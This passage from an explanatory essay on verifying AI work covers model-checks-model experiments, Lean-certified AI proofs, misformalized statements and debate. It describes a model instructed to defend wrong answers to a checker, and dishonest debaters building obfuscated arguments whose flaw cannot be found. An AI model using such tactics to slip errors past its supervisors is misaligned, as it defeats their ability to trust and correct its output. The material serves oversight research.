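Under Zhang and colleagues' assumptions about effort and mental load, someone who checked a product by redoing the whole multiplication might accept a wrong one up to 6.2% of the time because of slips. Someone who ran five random tests instead would accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91% of the time. But if the assumed load of the full multiplication were halved, redoing it would also meet both of their error targets.

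Nobody has measured these loads, or how reliably people carry out such checks. An average success rate wouldn't be enough, because *c* has to hold even when the model gives accurate information in a deliberately confusing way.

### Letting a model ask the questions

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which a second model questioned the first, then accepted or rejected its answer. They used 198 graduate-level science questions and 513 harder ones from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. This table counts an answer as accepted if the second model approved it and the first model never changed it. The last column is the likelihood ratio, calculated from the other two columns.

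| Questions | Model answering, model checking | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 67% | 4.5 |
| Science | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 4% | 54% | 12 |
| Science | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 57% | 1.5 |
| Harder exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 25% | 0.8 |
| Harder exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 73% | 2 |

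Haiku's approval was good evidence that an answer was correct on the science questions, but no evidence on the harder exam. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims, and so challenged only the parts it partly understood. The theorems don't cover these results, because the checking models chose their own questions and followed no fixed rule for accepting an answer.

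When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to every science question, Haiku accepted 6% of the answers. It accepted 9% when Sonnet was also told that a smaller model would check its answers, but the difference could be chance. Haiku accepted more of Sonnet's honest mistakes, 15%, probably because those occur mostly on hard questions.

### Proofs that a machine checks

A proof assistant removes almost all of these difficulties, since its checking is free of careless mistakes and unaffected by how persuasive the proof is. The best known is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013 to prove computer code correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

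In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers, grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. Both came with Lean versions. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says these certify the proofs well beyond the standard journals normally demand.

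No person could match this by reading. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the AI proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis has 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second would take 201 days without a break.

A person still has to compare the formal statement with the claim they had in mind. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries more about a mismatch between the two than about bugs in Lean.

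*The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) shows how small the discrepancy can be. Goldbach's conjecture, still unproved when Karazoupis ran the test, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis wrote a version that replaced exact equality with a subtraction that never goes below zero, so in effect it required two primes whose sum minus the target is 0. The primes 3 and 3 then work for every even target from 6 upwards. If the target is 20, 6 − 20 counts as 0.

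This misstated version of the conjecture passed all six checking programs Karazoupis used, with no added assumptions or unfinished steps. The programs made no mistake, because the statement they checked is true. A reader could have found the misstatement by trying the number 20.

A supervisor should therefore read the final statement and every definition it depends on, and test them on a few simple cases. For VP ≠ VNP, this means checking the definitions of the permanent and of the circuits that compute it. That takes some mathematical training, but far less than following the proof.

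The supervisor also needs to know that the code doesn't assume what it claims to prove, and that the checking program is sound. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends running tests on AI-written code before relying on it, and notes that Lean has had a soundness bug. Of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% came with some Lean code. A sign error has since led OpenAI to retract three of the papers that had no Lean code.

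The written proof can also differ from the one in the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that a Lean check of an AI's translation doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. Aaronson has little patience with people who declare a theorem unproved because of small differences like these. Both positions are reasonable, because if the formal statement is right, the theorem is true even if the written proof has a gap, but someone who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse its method still has to check it.

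### Arguments too long to search for flaws

Most questions have no formal statement, so the supervisor has to judge an argument in ordinary language. One bad step in a long argument can make the conclusion wrong, and even an honest expert may not be able to find that step. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem of *obfuscated arguments* in 2020, after running debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither knew where the mistake was.

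Suppose a number *N* has hundreds of digits and is the product of two large primes. An honest debater can use a fast test to show that *N* isn't prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater argues that *N* is prime because it has no prime factor up to some number *X* and none between *X* and the square root of *N*. One of these two claims about factors must be false. But the honest debater can't tell which without knowing roughly where the smaller factor lies, which could be as hard to find out as factoring *N*.

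In this example, the judge could decide to trust the fast test. In the physics debates, the honest and dishonest arguments looked much more alike. The honest debater could only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about any long, correct argument. Checking one random step of a 100-step argument finds a single flaw 1% of the time, so the judge would need 299 independent random checks to have a 95% chance of finding it.

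Irving and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the debaters, unlike real models, have unlimited computing power and can therefore find any flaw.

A supervisor could accept only arguments that are short enough to check in full, or that stay correct unless many steps fail. Chen and colleagues' robust calculations meet the second condition. But Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions couldn't be justified by either kind of argument.

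Another response is to change the rules of debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from UK AISI, relies on a newer protocol that its developers believe avoids the problem. The protocol assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities assigned to individual steps do not change the conclusion much.

An argument that needs all 1,000 of its steps to be right is far from stable. If each step independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole chain has a 37% chance of holding, but at 99.99% per step it has a 90% chance. No debater could estimate the probabilities that precisely, so the argument would need several independent lines of support instead of one long chain.

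The sketch also assumes that training brings both debaters close to their best possible play, and that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough. Neither assumption follows from the protocol's mathematics.

Some knowledge doesn't come from a chain of steps. A doctor who has seen hundreds of patients may recognise a rare disease and be right 90% of the time, yet be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. A model that has learned from millions of cases may know many things this way.
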